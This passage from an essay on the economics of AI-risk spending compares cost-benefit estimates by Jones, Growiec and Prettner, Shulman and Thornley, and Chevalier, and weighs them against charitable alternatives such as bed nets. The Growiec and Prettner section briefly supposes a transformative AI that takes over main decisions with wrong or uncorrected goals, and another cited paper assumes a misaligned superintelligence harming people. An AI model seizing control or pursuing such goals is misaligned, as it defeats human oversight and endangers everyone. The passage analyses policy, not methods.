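Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew the risk from between 0% and 2% and varied the other assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending barely reduced it. He compares these amounts with the nearly 4% of GDP that Americans gave up in the Covid pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he put the minimum at 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, though he said he couldn't name the exact figure.

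However, the baseline spending is higher than the model's own value of life justifies. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so 15.8% of that for ten years is roughly $88,000. This spending lowers the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption, which overstates the value of each life tenfold.

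If so, the 8.3% that Jones gives for a 0.5% risk is really the figure for a 5% risk. The claim that even a 1% risk is enough to justify spending would then fail, because a 1% risk justifies none under his other assumptions. Someone who accepts the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers would still want to spend trillions.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction a wise planner would accept in exchange for much faster growth. The planner adds up people's well-being over an unlimited future, so future generations count, but later years get less weight. For doom to occur, transformative AI has to arrive, take over the main decisions, and either have the wrong goals from the start or fail to correct its goals later. If each of these four events has a 50% chance, the risk of doom is 19%. Growiec and Prettner then compare a world without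 a takeover, where the economy grows 1.75% a year, with one where AI runs the economy and it grows 30% a year.

In their preferred case, the planner accepts the gamble only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If nobody could stop AI's development, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk, even under assumptions that make people less cautious.

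These results depend heavily on one number, which measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer. The tolerable risk is 45% when this number is 1, 0.28% when it is 1.5, and about 0.001% when it is 2. Above 1, there is a limit to how much wealth can improve life, so there is little to gain from the gamble.

Their figures also rest on a less obvious assumption, that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as the level at which life stops being worth living. If average consumption is around $47,000 a year, that level is one dollar a year. Raising it to $500 would lift the tolerable risk in the same formula from 0.28% to about 6%. Their advice may well point in the right direction, but the 0.28% reflects the formula more than it reflects AI.

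*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects instead that models such as Jones's assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people but don't account for what it would gain by doing so.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use the cost-benefit test that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and count only events that would kill at least five billion people. They use published estimates to put an American's chance of dying in such an event in the next decade at about 1%.

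Shulman and Thornley propose measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that these would together lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. They value those lives at $646 billion, using a cautious $7 million per life and a heavy discount because the benefit comes later. Under assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

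This is the soundest of the three estimates, but it isn't mainly about AI. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs it lists, and most of the rest would go on pandemics. According to the estimate, the pandemic measures would pay for themselves even if they prevented only outbreaks as bad as Covid, so most of the programme would still be worth having if AI proved a false alarm.

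At their cautious prices, the $10 billion for AI would break even if it lowered the overall risk by only 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. That is a low bar for government spending, though they don't show that AI governance would meet it.

### A life at $10 million or at $5,000

For a donor, the most important objection to the economic estimates is that all three compare safety with ordinary consumption, such as cars and restaurant meals, rather than with other charitable causes. A reply to Impatient_Longtermist's forum post pointed out that charities can save a life for roughly one two-thousandth of the value that Jones uses. Safety could therefore be a better use of money than ordinary consumption but a worse one than mosquito nets.

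Under Jones's assumptions, spending a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, would lower the risk of extinction by 0.25 percentage points. Counting everyone on earth, that would save about 21 million people, at $1.5 million each. A donor who believed those numbers would buy bed nets, which save about 300 times as many lives for the same money. But Jones chose the effectiveness figure as an illustration, and the first few billion dollars might achieve far more per dollar than the rest. For that reason, the lives-based calculation for global health doesn't rely on Jones's figure.

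Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was using the standard method of government cost-benefit analysis, which counts a country's own citizens and might persuade people with access to budgets, and wasn't trying to rank charities. That is a good reply where governments are concerned, because a finance minister does choose between public spending and leaving the money with taxpayers, and ministers who cut an AI institute don't send the savings to malaria programmes.

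The two comparisons require very different reductions in risk. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, a government can justify spending $10 billion on AI if it lowers the risk of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by 0.0015 percentage points. A donor who could buy bed nets instead needs a reduction of 0.04 points, about 26 times as much, because $10 billion of nets would save two million people. An AI institution could therefore be worth funding with taxes but not with donations. Donors pay more than half the estimated cost of AI governance, so the value-of-life models don't justify most of the spending.

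Governments don't always spend as these models recommend, either. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) roughly estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion to halve a very small risk from asteroids, another danger that could kill everyone. That implies a value of around $0.75 million per American life. At that value, the benefit of Shulman and Thornley's measures would shrink from $646 billion to about $69 billion, far below the cost.

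Her figure describes what governments do, not what they should do. She suggests that voters may find tiny risks hard to judge, or may not think of extinction as billions of separate deaths. Countries also have a reason to let others pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects every country. AI safety would also benefit countries that didn't pay for it, and some might even speed up their own AI development while careful countries slowed down.

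### What does the spending achieve?

Every estimate of *L* includes a guess about how much the money lowers the risk. Chevalier notes that asteroid defence is much better understood. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and measured how much its path changed.

The forum post *If you spend 8000 times less on AI alignment* argues that uncertainty doesn't justify spending little. Suppose there is a 50% chance that money reduces the AI risk about as well as it reduces risks we understand, and a 50% chance that it does nothing. Spending on AI would then be at least half as effective as military spending, so a country that spends thousands of times less on it has its priorities wrong.

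The reasoning is valid because only the average effect matters. An institution with a 10% chance of averting a loss of 20,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing has an *L* of 2,000, the same as one that is sure to avert 2,000. The weakness is that the assumed 50% chance that money works is unsupported. If the chance is 1%, the answer is 50 times smaller. With *B* at 100 and *R* at 40, an *L* of 2,000 gives a break-even probability of 3%, but if *L* is only 40, building isn't worthwhile even if the danger is certain.

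The decision to fund AI governance should depend on how much it would reduce the risk, but people often argue only about how likely the danger is. Someone who thinks the danger is 50% likely but governance is useless should oppose the funding, while someone who thinks it is 5% likely and expects a good institution to halve the risk should support it.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

As *L* grows, the break-even probability shrinks toward zero. If *B* is 100, *R* is 0 and *L* is 10 billion, the break-even probability is one in 100 million. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. If the possible loss is large enough, even the smallest chance of preventing it seems to justify any sacrifice.

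Some of the economic results come close to this. In one of Growiec and Prettner's cases, AI adds an extinction risk that never exceeds about one in a million a year. With a very low discount rate and very fast growth, their planner would still give up 86% of all consumption every year to eliminate that risk. With a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, the figure falls to 1%.

Shulman and Thornley accept the objection against arguments that rely on future generations. If the loss of all future people outweighed everything else, they say, a government would have to impose extreme sacrifices on the living for tiny reductions in risk. It might build sealed underground colonies and cut pensions and medical care to pay for them. Voters would throw that government out. A cost-benefit test avoids this problem because it rests largely on what citizens themselves would pay to reduce the risk.

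Leaving out future generations limits *L* but doesn't remove the difficulty. At $10 million each, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3.4 quadrillion. The highest estimate of the world's yearly spending on AI governance is $1.4 billion, which would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by one part in 2.4 million. Nobody could tell whether a programme had lowered the chance by that much. A planetary defence office or a laboratory studying supervolcanoes could make the same argument.

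Ignoring any chance below some cut-off, such as one in a million, can lead a government to reject useful measures. A thousand small measures might each lower the risk by less than the cut-off but together lower it by a useful amount. The government would reject them all if it judged each one separately, though it would accept them as a single programme.

A small effect on a large, well-supported risk is different from a small chance that there is any risk at all. Wearing a seat belt on a single journey is very unlikely to save a life, but nobody calls it fanatical, because we know that cars crash and seat belts work. Most experts' estimates of the AI danger aren't tiny, so the objection is weaker against *p* than against the claim that a particular institute makes a difference.

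If the money would otherwise go to preventing another catastrophe, such as a pandemic, *B* also includes a small chance of averting a vast loss. The size of the stakes is then not enough to decide between the two programmes, so the funder has to ask which is more likely to work.
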